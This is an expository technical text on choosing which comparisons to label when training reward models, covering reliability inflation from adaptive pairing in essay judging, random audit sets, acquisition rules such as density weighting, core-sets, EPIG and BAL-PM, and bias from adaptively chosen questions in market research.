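Alastair Pollitt, who helped develop the adaptive method, objected that the simulations did not represent real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then collected real judgements of 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and 16 different examiners judged randomly chosen pairs of the same essays, with about 13 per essay. Examiners from the first group also compared 20 of the essays in almost every possible pairing, including the pairings that adaptive selection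 tends to avoid.

Vitello and Bramley (2017) report in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* that reliability was 0.97 in the adaptive study, 0.82 for the all-pairs comparisons and 0.70 in the random study. The version published in 2019 revised the last two figures to 0.84 and 0.72. The random study's scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, despite their much lower reliability.

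Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data and highlighted how far the scale had stretched. The published scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive study, 1.77 in the random study and 1.52 for all the data combined. A reliability of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 4.65 implies a typical error of about 0.8, and the same error with a standard deviation of 1.52 gives a reliability of about 0.7. This calculation is rough, because the errors would also shrink on a narrower scale, but it suggests that much of the apparent reliability came from the stretching.

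The method's defenders eventually accepted much of the criticism. In one study that Kimbell describes, two panels ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability figures were about 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The gap was smaller in mathematics, where two studies found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 alongside reliabilities of about 0.9. In a 2018 study for the company running the software, Carolina Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch simulated 100 scripts over 40 rounds, repeating each setting 40 times. All settings inflated reliability in the first ten rounds, and adaptive pairing added more inflation when judges were inconsistent. When judges discriminated well, adaptive pairing reached a high true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

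They recommended keeping paired scripts at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart, and not trusting the coefficient until round 15 with the smaller gap or round 12 with the larger. These gaps lose some of the efficiency that motivated adaptive pairing. A pair 1.5 points apart provides about 60% as much Fisher information as an evenly matched pair, and a pair 2.5 points apart provides 28%. The original 0.67-point gap provided about 90%. Bramley told Kimbell that a 1.5-point gap and 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but still asked whether adaptivity was worth it, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more rounds. Kimbell answers that developers should adjust the degree of adaptivity instead of treating it as all or nothing.

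Statistical corrections also help, but they need tuning. Hamilton and Tawn tested four penalties that pull extreme scores towards the middle. In simulations with adaptive pairing, only one recovered the correct spread of scores. On the real essays, that penalty had to be stronger, and the stronger setting shrank the scores from random pairing too much. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a coefficient that compares the spread of the average posterior scores with the remaining uncertainty. In their simulations, it rose with ranking accuracy. However, the coefficient is still calculated from the selected comparisons and the model fitted to them, so an independent check remains necessary.

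### Auditing with random comparisons

For an independent check, the developer draws a random audit set of comparisons from the deployment distribution, has judges label them, and keeps them out of training. If records of real use exist, the comparisons should come from those, because a random sample of the pool has the same gaps as the pool. The same judges should label the audit comparisons as part of their normal queue, so that differences in instructions or fatigue don't distort the result. At *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s estimated prices, 400 audit comparisons would cost between $40 and $280.

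The developer then checks calibration, which is whether outcomes that the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For each comparison, they record the model's favourite and its predicted chance of winning, group comparisons with similar predictions, and count how often judges chose the favourite. The most confident group deserves the closest look. In the medicine example, an audit set of 400 would contain about eight dose questions. Suppose the model gives its favourite about a 0.97 chance in 60 of the 400 comparisons, including those eight. If the predictions were right, the favourite would win about 58 of the 60. Suppose it instead wins about 50 of the 52 ordinary comparisons but only two of the eight about doses. The total is then about 52, or 87%, which is almost five standard errors below 97%.

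Overall accuracy could easily hide this, since the dose questions reduce agreement with judges across the whole audit set by only about 1.5 percentage points. Calibration on the actively selected labels would not show it either, because uncertainty sampling collects very few comparisons with predictions as high as 0.97.

The developer can also use the audit set to detect a stretched scale like the one in the essay study. They keep the scores fixed and find the multiplier b for which logistic(b × score difference) best predicts the judges' choices. A value near 1 means the differences are about the right size, and a value below 1 means they are too large. In the ten-level example, b would be about 0.6.

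To check coverage, the developer sorts the pool, the audit set and the labelled comparisons into regions and counts each. If the pool and the audit set differ, the pool itself is missing something. If they match, as they do in this example, any gap comes from selection. With 400 labels from each source, the counts might look like this:

| Region | Random audit labels | Actively selected labels | Predicted win rate of favourite in audit | Actual win rate in audit |
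|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 280 | 310 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Coding | 80 | 72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 32 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Medicine doses | 8 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Translation has too few active labels, but with only 32 comparisons the gap between 0.76 and 0.72 could easily be chance. Eight dose questions are too few to measure judges' preferences well, but they are enough to reject the model's prediction. If the favourite won 97% of the time, as the model predicts, the chance of six or more losses in eight would be about 1 in 50 million.

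As in the pilot, the regions should include attributes that the reward model does not use. If the developer grouped comparisons by the reward model's internal representation, dose questions might be grouped with the questions the model already confuses them with. A similar table can show which groups of people are missing.

A developer who had never thought of dose questions would not give them a row, but can still discover them by reading the audit comparisons where the model was confident and wrong. In the example, the response the model favoured lost in eight of the 60 most confident comparisons, and six of those eight were about doses.

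Some regions are too rare for a random audit to find reliably. If a region never appears among 400 random comparisons, the developer can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about 0.75% of deployment. For known dangers rarer than that, searching deliberately, as Attenberg and Provost suggested, is more effective than enlarging the audit set. If the developer labels more dose questions after an audit and refits the model, they should test the new version on a fresh random set, because the old set has already influenced the training data.

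## Choosing queries that keep the sample representative

Developers can reduce the risk of missing regions of the pool and wasting labels by changing the acquisition rule, which selects the comparisons to label. A labelled sample can represent the pool by containing each kind of comparison in the same proportion as the pool, or by containing some of every kind. These aims conflict when the labelling budget is small, and the published rules differ mainly in which one they favour.

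### A pool of eight comparisons

Suppose a developer has eight unlabelled comparisons and can pay for three labels. Three comparisons come from requests for everyday advice, two from coding questions, and two from garbled requests, where judges pick an answer at random. The last comes from a question about a medicine dose, on which the model is confident and wrong. Two comparisons of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, except for the two garbled ones, which have a similarity of 0.1. Two comparisons of different kinds also have a similarity of 0.1, and each comparison has a similarity of 1 with itself.

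| Comparison | Request | Model's probability for its favourite | Uncertainty | Average similarity to pool | Uncertainty × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | advice | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| B | advice | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| C | advice | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| D | coding | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | coding | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| F | garbled | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
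| G | garbled | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| H | medicine dose | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the predicted outcome in bits, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain result. A rule that picks the most uncertain requests selects F, G and D, so two of the three labels go to requests the model can't learn anything from.

### Density weighting

Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, worked on tasks such as extracting information from text. Their information density rule multiplies uncertainty by similarity to the rest of the pool:

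score(x) = uncertainty(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β.

The table's last column gives the scores for β = 1, at which the rule picks A, B and D. It avoids both garbled requests because nothing else in the pool resembles them. At β = 0.1 the rule picks A, D and F, and F is one of the garbled requests. At β = 0 the rule is plain uncertainty sampling.

The same mechanism ranks the dose question last by a wide margin, because the question is rare and apparently settled. The rule also doesn't account for similarity among the queries it selects. A and B are near neighbours, so labelling one probably makes a label for the other less useful, but the scores don't change until the developer refits the model. Computing the similarities for a pool of 10,000 takes about 50 million pairwise calculations, though the developer only does it once.

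Favouring common cases is often the safer mistake when the reward model is misspecified. In the earlier pool of 900 open-ended and 100 yes-or-no questions, uncertainty sampling used all 100 labels on the yes-or-no questions and reversed the sign of w. Suppose instead that each question's score is its uncertainty times its average similarity to the pool, where similarity is 1 within a type and 0 between types. If the starting model has w near 0.89, an open-ended question scores 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a yes-or-no question scores 0.87 × 0.1 = 0.09. All 100 labels then go to open-ended questions. This sample is just as one-sided, but the fitted w is about 1.0, and the average loss over the pool is 0.434, compared with 0.432 for the best w.

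### Core-sets

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ignore the model's uncertainty and try to leave no pool item far from a labelled one. They derived an upper bound on the loss from training on a subset, and showed that minimising the bound is equivalent to the k-centre problem. For a budget of b labels, this means choosing the set that minimises

max over pool items i of (distance from i to its nearest labelled item).

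Finding the exact solution takes a lot of computation, so the method starts with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly labels the pool item furthest from everything labelled so far. The largest distance from any pool item to its nearest labelled item is then at most twice the smallest achievable. A slower optimisation routine can improve on the greedy answer.

If distance is one minus similarity, the largest gap in the pool of eight falls to 0.2 with five labels, one each for advice, coding, F, G and H. The method therefore selects the dose question even though the model's predictions give no reason to label it. However, it also uses two labels on the garbled requests, and advice gets only one label in five despite making up three-eighths of the pool.

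Sener and Savarese recognised that the method is sensitive to outliers and let the optimiser leave a limited number of items uncovered. If it can leave two uncovered, three labels are enough, one for advice, one for coding and one for F, G or H. The distances give no reason to prefer H, the dose question, so the optimiser could just as easily drop it as drop junk. Coverage also depends on the representation used to measure distance. If the network represents dose questions much like ordinary ones, a label on an ordinary question appears to cover them too.

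### Mixing in random choices

The simplest protection is to draw a share ε of the queries uniformly at random from the pool and choose the rest by score. With three labels and ε = 1/3, the developer picks F and G by score and draws the third query at random from the other six, so H has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. That is weak protection in such a small pool, but it improves with the number of labels and doesn't require a measure of similarity.

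In the larger medicine example, 200 of 10,000 comparisons were about doses. With 400 labels and ε = 0.2, the developer draws 80 comparisons at random, and the chance that none concerns doses is 0.98^80, or about 20%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 random labels, which means raising ε to about 0.37. More than a third of the labels are then no more informative than random sampling would provide, and those random draws still include only about three dose questions on average. The larger benefit of mixing in random draws is that every comparison has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which importance weighting requires.

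Other methods make the whole selection random but favour high scores. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) proposes drawing comparison i with probability

a_i^α / (a_1^α + … + a_N^α),

where a_i is its acquisition score. Setting α = 0 gives random sampling, and a large α almost always takes comparisons in order of score. A developer can start with a low α, when the model knows little, and raise it later. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition*, compared this power rule with a softmax, which makes the probability proportional to e^(β × score), and with a soft-rank rule that uses only the order of the scores. In each case a higher β brings the selection closer to taking the top scores, as *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) notes.

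Kirsch and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid redundant batches. Developers usually send judges many comparisons at once, and the highest-scoring ones may be near-copies of each other because the rule scores each one separately. The researchers found their random methods much faster than BADGE and BatchBALD, two algorithms that choose whole batches jointly, with comparable performance in many settings. The power and softmax rules were fairly insensitive to β, and β = 1 generally worked well, whereas soft-rank was much more sensitive. The random methods add negligible computation to top-score selection, and the researchers saw no reason to keep using the latter. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) implements all three rules by adding random noise to each score, or to its logarithm or rank, and taking the highest totals.

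How much these rules protect a neglected region depends on the scores. On the first draw from the pool of eight, H has a 12.5% chance under a uniform draw, 6.6% under softmax with β = 1, 3% under the power rule with an exponent of 1, and less than 0.01% under softmax with β = 10. The power rule gives no chance to a comparison whose score is exactly zero. With committee disagreement, that includes any comparison on which all the members agree, even if they are all wrong. Uniform mixing guarantees every comparison a minimum chance, whatever its score.

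### Scoring a query by what it teaches about deployment

Expected information gain, which researchers often call BALD when they compute it from model disagreement, values anything that narrows down the parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues changed the objective in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023). Their rule, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), starts from a target distribution of inputs p*, such as the deployment distribution. The score of a candidate x is

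EPIG(x) = average over x* drawn from p* of I(y; y* | x, x*),

where y is the judge's answer to the candidate, y* is the answer to the target case, and I is mutual information, the amount that learning one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. In classification, maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected loss on target cases after the new label, with the expectation taken under the model's own beliefs.

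Suppose a committee's members disagree about whether judges like rhyming poems and, separately, whether they like comments in code. On a poem comparison, half the members give the rhyming poem a 0.9 probability of being preferred and half give it 0.1. On a coding comparison, half give the commented program 0.7 and half give it 0.3. Expected information gain is 0.37 for the poem comparison and 0.08 for the coding comparison, so selecting by information gain picks the poem comparison.

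In deployment, however, only 2% of comparisons depend on rhyme, while 30% depend on comments. If the members predict 0.8 or 0.2 on the deployed poem comparisons, the poem query gives 0.12 units of information about each one, which averages to 0.0024 over all of deployment. The code query gives only 0.013 units about each deployed comparison that depends on comments, but this averages to 0.0039 over all of deployment, so EPIG picks the code query.

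The idea is as old as the complaint about selective sampling. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* traces it to MacKay's 1992 paper, which called it mean marginal information gain, and also proposes a variant that still seeks information about the model's parameters but discounts information irrelevant to a given set of test cases.

The developer needs a sample of unlabelled cases from deployment. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) mentions the pool as a possible substitute, but this gives no protection when the pool differs from deployment. The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 10,000 candidates against 1,000 target cases means 10 million pairs, each with four combinations of answers for every committee member. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the rule to a frozen network that predicts from a table of labelled examples.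 The developer can add the candidate to the table with each possible label and read off the new predictions without retraining.

EPIG can't find a region where the committee is unanimously wrong. *When, Where, How* points out that a candidate gives zero information about a target exactly when none of the candidate's possible labels would change the prediction there. In the medicine example, committee members gave the longer dose answer 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, so the expected information from a dose question is almost zero, even if the target sample is full of them. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG also ignores what a query would teach about a model's hyperparameters, such as the assumed smoothness of the function it is fitting. A model that assumes the wrong smoothness can be confident where it shouldn't be.

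### BAL-PM: spreading out the prompts

Several groups have built rules specifically for preference data. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that BALD alone selected redundant comparisons. Their pool contained 92,858 recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch BALD chose were distinct.

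Their alternative, BAL-PM, picks the comparison with the highest value of

expected information gain + β × entropy of the labelled prompts, with x added.

Entropy here measures how widely the prompts spread through the space in which a language model represents them. The algorithm doesn't need the full entropy, only the part that depends on the candidate prompt x:

log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d.

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not. n(x) is the number of labelled prompts within D(x)/2 of x, d is the number of dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt scores higher if it is in a sparse region, and lower once the developer has labelled its neighbours. The algorithm computes the distances once and updates the counts after each pick, so it can spread out a batch without retraining.

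BAL-PM chose batches of entirely distinct prompts for almost the whole experiment. Random sampling repeated few prompts within a batch but accumulated repeats over time. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same loss on held-out Reddit comparisons, whereas BALD showed no advantage. The saving was 32% with a 70-billion-parameter base model and 31% with a 140-billion-parameter one. BAL-PM also beat the softmax, soft-rank and power versions of BALD. These savings correspond to small differences in quality, since the plotted Reddit losses for the smallest model lie roughly between 0.61 and 0.63, and guessing gives 0.69.

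The entropy term has the opposite effect to density weighting. A prompt type that accounts for half the pool gets no extra labels for being common, so the sample covers a wider range of prompts but departs further from the pool's proportions. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also give high scores to nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its representation space. The information term should reduce that risk, since it is zero for coin-toss pairs, but with a large enough β the entropy term would still outweigh it.

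### Active reward modelling: spread and informative outcomes

Shen and colleagues argue that a good set of comparisons should cover the representation space and have outcomes that are not obvious in advance. They apply D-optimal design to the last layer of the reward model, using the difference between two answers' last-layer features as the input. They search for the batch whose Fisher information has the largest determinant. A past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels. They chose D-optimality partly because it doesn't require the developer to specify target cases, but this also means that the calculation doesn't use the deployment distribution.

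Finding the best batch exactly is intractable. Shen and colleagues instead give every candidate a weight of 1, measure how fast the determinant changes with each weight, and take the candidates with the largest effect. Differentiating the determinant shows that this ranks candidates by

p(1 − p) × xᵀ M⁻¹ x,

where p is the predicted probability and M is the information matrix for all the candidates together. Suppose 98 of 100 candidates differ along one direction and the other two along an unrelated one, with the same p within each group. Each of the 98 scores about 0.01 and each of the two scores 0.5. The value of p cancels out, so the two rare comparisons come first even if the model gives their favourites a 97% chance. Under this rule a developer would find the dose questions, provided that the last layer represents them as a separate direction.

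Because the shortcut scores candidates one at a time, identical comparisons get identical scores and can enter the same batch, whereas the exact determinant would discount the second copy. This may be one reason Shen and colleagues' method worked better with smaller batches in their tests of sizes from 125 to 1,000. Retraining their small scoring network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent updates were practical.

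In a two-dimensional illustration, they compared the pairs that different rules choose. Uncertainty sampling picked pairs with similar scores, while the D-optimal rule picked varied points and often compared many of them with a single anchor. In the main experiments, both versions of their rule ranked answers better than the other methods, and their results varied less between runs. All the methods improved when judges could compare answers to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling improved most. Such comparisons require judges to place answers to different prompts on a common scale, which is demanding for humans.

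### Spending labels only where the winner is unclear

Zhao and Jun's starting point is that a reward model has to predict the right winner for every pair in the pool. For a pair whose score difference is d, they track a confidence interval and select the pair with the largest

half-width of the interval − |estimated d|.

The result is positive only if the interval includes zero, so the rule stops selecting a pair once the winner is clear. The rule considers both width, which optimal design targets, and closeness to zero, which uncertainty sampling targets.

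In the dose example, the model with a separate length parameter for dose questions gave an expected difference of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 4. With a half-width of two standard deviations, a dose question scores 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. Ordinary questions all score below zero, because the model's estimate that a hundred words are worth 0.9 points is already accurate to within about 0.1. This rule therefore selects dose questions first, whereas uncertainty sampling only moved them up the list. Without the separate parameter, a dose question scores 0.8 − 3.6 = −2.8, and the rule does not select it.

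Zhao and Jun also derive an ideal allocation, which minimises the largest ratio of interval width to |d| over the pool. They call its guarantee instance-dependent because the number of labels required depends on how close the pairs in the pool are. In a simple case with k unrelated directions, where the last has a small margin m and the others have a margin of 1, a G-optimal method needs on the order of k/m² labels and their greedy rule needs about k + 1/m². For k = 15 and m = 0.1, the G-optimal method needs 1,500 labels and the greedy rule 115, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule needs fewer because it stops querying the 14 easy directions.

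Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of the allocation on 100 artificial pairs in 15 dimensions. Forty were near-ties that shared a direction different from the one that determined the winner. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40, left wide intervals for many of the other 60, and did far worse than every other method. The version with the formal guarantee needs more labels than the one they tested. Judges must label all the selected pairs again at the end, because the confidence bound isn't valid for data that the algorithm chose in response to earlier answers.

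Neither version accounts for how often a pair type occurs in deployment. A rare pair counts as much as a common one, and pairs with small margins need the most labels. This is reasonable under their assumption that the model can represent people's preferences exactly. With the crude length model from earlier, a rule that selects pairs with small margins would again favour yes-or-no questions.

### A rule that reduces to uncertainty sampling

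Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, select comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They adapt the Sharpe ratio from finance to score each pair, by calculating how large the training update would be for each answer the judge could give, then dividing the average size by its standard deviation. SHARP treats the two answers as equally likely, while W-SHARP uses the model's predicted probability p.

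Belakaria and colleagues' formulas simplify to 1 / |2p − 1| for SHARP and 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1| for W-SHARP. Both fall steadily as p moves away from one half, so both rank pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does. That probably explains why they found that the two performed similarly. They select the top-scoring sixth of each batch, with no diversity term or random draws, and warn that this "may bias the distribution of selected examples". They suggest adding importance sampling in future work.

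### Tests beyond the pool

Only Melo and colleagues clearly tested what happens when deployment differs from the pool.

| Method | Data and judges | Compared with | Reported result | Test cases from outside the pool's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAL-PM (Melo and colleagues) | Recorded human choices between summaries | Random, BALD and three randomised versions of BALD | 33% fewer labels than random on Reddit posts, 68% fewer on news | Yes: 2,284 comparisons of news summaries |
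| D-optimal on the last layer (Shen and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless prompts, three language models, existing reward models as judges | Uncertainty, largest predicted gap, feature spread, core-set and BatchBALD | Better rankings and best-of-500 answers, over five runs | No |
| Width minus margin (Zhao and Jun) | Recorded human choices on helpfulness and harmlessness | Random, uncertainty, selective sampling, widest interval and D-optimal | Higher accuracy than all five, over 50 runs | Partly: new answers, but prompts from the same dataset |
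| SHARP (Belakaria and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless prompts, Reddit comments | Ordinary DPO | Win rate up to 5% better, with GPT-4o as judge | No |

Melo and colleagues selected comparisons only from the Reddit data, then measured loss on the news summaries as well. BALD also beat random sampling on the news summaries, though it had not on Reddit. A test on the pool's own distribution can therefore miss a difference between acquisition rules that appears on other data. The 68% saving is for one kind of shift, between two summarisation tasks, and at least some of the losses in that comparison were close to 0.69, the loss from guessing.

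Zhao and Jun's partial test used 1,000 held-out prompts, with eight answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B, a model that didn't write the answers in the pool. This resembles training a reward model on old answers and then using it on a new model's output. Two larger reward models scored the answers that each trained reward model ranked highest. The results favoured their rule over all five baselines, with the smallest margins over D-optimal design, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

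The main results in all four papers are averages over a test set, so they could hide errors in a region as small as the dose questions.

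## Deciding whether a Bayesian fit may ignore how queries were chosen

A developer fitting a reward model to labelled comparisons must decide whether the fit should allow for how an algorithm chose the questions. Bayesian statisticians have a short proof that it need not, but the proof rests on conditions that preference data can easily break. Market researchers, who have asked consumers adaptive questions for decades, have shown that estimates from such questions can be biased. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the two results concern different kinds of error.

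### Why the acquisition rule cancels out

Let r stand for the reward, meaning one complete setting of the model's parameters. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the comparisons in the order the developer asked them, and y₁, y₂ and so on the judges' answers. For a given r, the probability of the whole record is

P(record | r) = q(x₁) × P(y₁ | x₁, r) × q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, r) × …

Each q is the probability that the acquisition rule picks that comparison, given the comparisons and answers so far. Each P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the judge's answer. The rule depends only on recorded data, not on people's true preferences, so r doesn't appear in any q.

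By Bayes' rule, the posterior is this probability times the prior (the probability of r before any answers), divided by the sum of that product over every possible r. The q terms are the same for every r, so they cancel. The posterior is therefore the same as if the developer had fixed that list of comparisons in advance.

Suppose there are two possible rewards, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first, judges pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and under the second they pick it 40% of the time. A judge picks the longer answer to the opening question. The rule then chooses the next question with probability 0.9, and the judge picks the shorter answer. Leaving out the probability of choosing the opening question, the record has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144 under the first reward and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216 under the second, so their posterior probabilities are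 40% and 60%. If the rule had chosen the second question with probability 0.01, both products would be 90 times smaller and the posterior would be the same.

The developer therefore doesn't need to know the selection probabilities. The argument covers rules that always take the top-ranked comparison, which importance weights can't correct. It also covers the decision to stop asking, if that decision depends only on the record.

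MacKay (1992) based his case for ignoring selection on the likelihood principle, which holds that inferences should depend on the data we have, not on data we might have gathered. Robert Mislevy and his co-authors reached the parallel result for computerised adaptive tests, which give a pupil a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. A common model for these tests makes the chance of a right answer the logistic function of the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty, which is Bradley-Terry with the pupil competing against the question. If one pupil gets three questions from an adaptive test, and another gets the same three on a printed sheet and gives the same answers, the posterior for their abilities is the same.

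### Adaptive questions in market research

Conjoint analysis is a market-research method that uses buyers' answers about whole products to estimate how much they value each feature. Its most popular adaptive version asks respondents to rate how much they prefer one product to another, and picks pairs that they are predicted to like almost equally. This resembles uncertainty sampling, except that each answer is a number instead of a choice. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that this version tends to overestimate the value of every feature, by a larger proportion when the value is small.

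They proved this for a product with two features. Suppose a respondent values a bag's pocket at 2 and its handle at 1, and each rating includes a random error from the standard normal distribution. The software first asks how much better a bag with only the pocket is than a bag with only the handle. The answer is 2 − 1 plus the error. The software then asks directly about whichever feature looks less valuable, because that makes the next pair more nearly balanced, and calculates the other feature's value from the two answers.

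If the opening error is above −1, which happens 84% of the time, the pocket still looks more valuable and the software asks about the handle. The answer about the handle is right on average. The pocket's estimate is that answer plus the opening difference, which includes the opening error. Errors above −1 average 0.288, so the pocket's estimate is too high by 0.288 on average. If the opening error is below −1, the handle looks more valuable and the software asks about the pocket. The handle's estimate is the pocket's answer minus the opening difference. Errors below −1 average −1.525, so subtracting them makes the handle's estimate too high by 1.525 on average.

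Overall, the pocket's estimate is too high by 0.841 × 0.288 and the handle's by 0.159 × 1.525. Both equal 0.242, which is 12% of the pocket's value and 24% of the handle's. If the software had asked about the handle regardless of the opening answer, the opening error would have averaged zero and both estimates would have been unbiased.

Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. When software searches many possible questions for the pair that looks most balanced, it tends to pick one that looks balanced partly because of earlier errors. The respondent's answer is then more lopsided than the software predicted, and the update overcorrects.

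Their simulations followed the same pattern. They gave ten features true values from 10 to 100 and simulated 1,000 respondents, who each answered 20 adaptive questions. The estimates were 18% too high for the least valuable feature and 12% too high for the most valuable. This difference matters when a firm converts values into money, because the firm divides each estimate by the estimated value of a price cut. A boot compartment that was truly worth $150 to customers came out at $142, so a firm that could add one for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

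In another set of simulations, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average bias was 4.21 points. It fell to 0.11 when the software ignored balance in choosing questions. It was also negligible, at 0.20, when the researchers kept the adaptively chosen questions but drew fresh response errors, so the bias comes from using the same errors both to choose the questions and to estimate the values. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and had declined only slightly by the fortieth.

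The evidence from real respondents is weaker. In a study of laptop bags, 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered adaptive ones. The adaptive estimates were 42% larger on average, and estimated willingness to pay for a handle was about $28 with adaptive questions and about $16 with fixed ones. However, the groups contained different people, the differences between their estimates for individual features were large and went in both directions, and the expected link between a feature's value and its relative bias was not statistically significant. Hauser and Toubia also cite an earlier study that estimated the bias at 6.6% on average.

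They looked for benefits that might justify the bias and found none. The adaptive design was about 26.5% less efficient than a fixed one in simulation, and the real respondents' ratings were noisier. Near-ties also don't add the information to ratings that they add to choice data. In a separate simulation of 200 people making choices, Hauser and Toubia found no significant difference in errors between adaptive and fixed questions. The adaptive rule in that test targeted the values with the most uncertain estimates, so the result doesn't show that rules seeking only near-ties avoid the problem. Adaptive pairing of pupils' scripts, which does seek near-ties, exaggerated the spread of the estimated scores even though the examiners made choices rather than ratings.

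### When respondents differ from each other

Shrinkage, a common remedy for noisy estimates, pulls each respondent's estimated values towards the average for everyone. Hauser and Toubia found that it did not mitigate the bias, because adaptive questions also distort that average.

Suppose each respondent's values for the pocket and the handle are drawn independently and uniformly between 20 and 80, and answers contain no error. The first question reveals which feature the respondent values less, and the second asks for the value of that feature. Answers to the second question therefore average 40, although the average value is 50. In a simulation with ten features and noisy answers, a single regression on everyone's answers estimated the average value at 32, when the true average was 55. Hauser and Toubia also simulated hierarchical Bayes, the standard shrinkage method, which estimates a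 typical respondent and each individual together. It too underestimated the population averages.

In the error-free example, someone who says that the handle is worth 15 less than the pocket and that the handle is worth 35 must value the pocket at 50. A fit that keeps both answers and allows each person their own values recovers everyone's values exactly, and the average is 50. The biased average of 40 arises only if the fit omits the opening answer or assumes that everyone has the same values. A reward model has the same problem if the acquisition rule adapts to each judge separately but the model uses one set of parameters for all judges.

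### Averages that come out too low

Adaptive collection can also bias estimates downwards. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) studies rules that return to options with good results, such as a clinical trial that assigns more patients to a promising treatment. It proves that the expected value of each option's average result is below its true mean, unless the number of times the rule samples the option doesn't depend on that option's own results. The proof needs two conditions. If the rule would pick an option, it must still pick it when that option's average is higher and all else is equal. When the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Several standard rules satisfy both conditions, including always picking the option with the highest average so far, and doing so most of the time with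 occasional random choices.

Their simplest example fits answer styles as well as treatments. Suppose judges compare a formal style and a chatty style against a standard answer, once each. A third comparison goes to whichever style did better, or to the formal one if they tie. The observed win rate of the formal style is then too low on average by

½ × f(1 − f)c,

where f and c are the two styles' true win rates. With f = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.06, so the formal style appears to win 54% of the time. If it loses its opening comparison and the chatty style wins, nobody tests it again and its record stays at zero. A lucky win, by contrast, always leads to another test, which tends to bring the average back down.

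The size of the bias depends on the selection rule. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, an upper-confidence rule, which gives extra credit to less-tested options, eventually removed the bias for the best option, but always choosing the current leader did not. The theorem applies to plain averages, not fitted rewards, so it doesn't predict whether a reward model's scores will be too high or too low.

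### Two meanings of being right on average

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, used the likelihood principle to respond to the conjoint findings. They accepted that sampling experiments show a bias, but argued that the dependence of questions on earlier answers can be ignored in estimation once the data are observed.

Hauser and Toubia's two-feature proof concerns the average error of the estimates when the true values are fixed and the survey is repeated many times. Liu and colleagues instead fix the data and consider what someone should believe about the true values. Their argument guarantees calibration averaged over the prior. If we repeatedly draw a reward from the prior, run the entire adaptive procedure on it and record the posterior, then among all the runs in which the posterior gives some statement an 80% probability, the statement is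 true in 80%. This follows from the definition of the posterior and holds for any acquisition rule that uses only recorded answers.

In the answer-style example, suppose each style's win rate has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After w wins in n comparisons, the posterior mean is (w + 1) / (n + 2). If a formal style with a true rate of 0.6 competes with a chatty style with a rate of 0.5, the formal style's posterior mean averages 0.54 over repeated runs, which is no better than its raw win rate. If the styles' true rates are instead drawn from the uniform prior, the posterior mean averages exactly 0.50, which is the true average, while the raw win rate averages 0.46.

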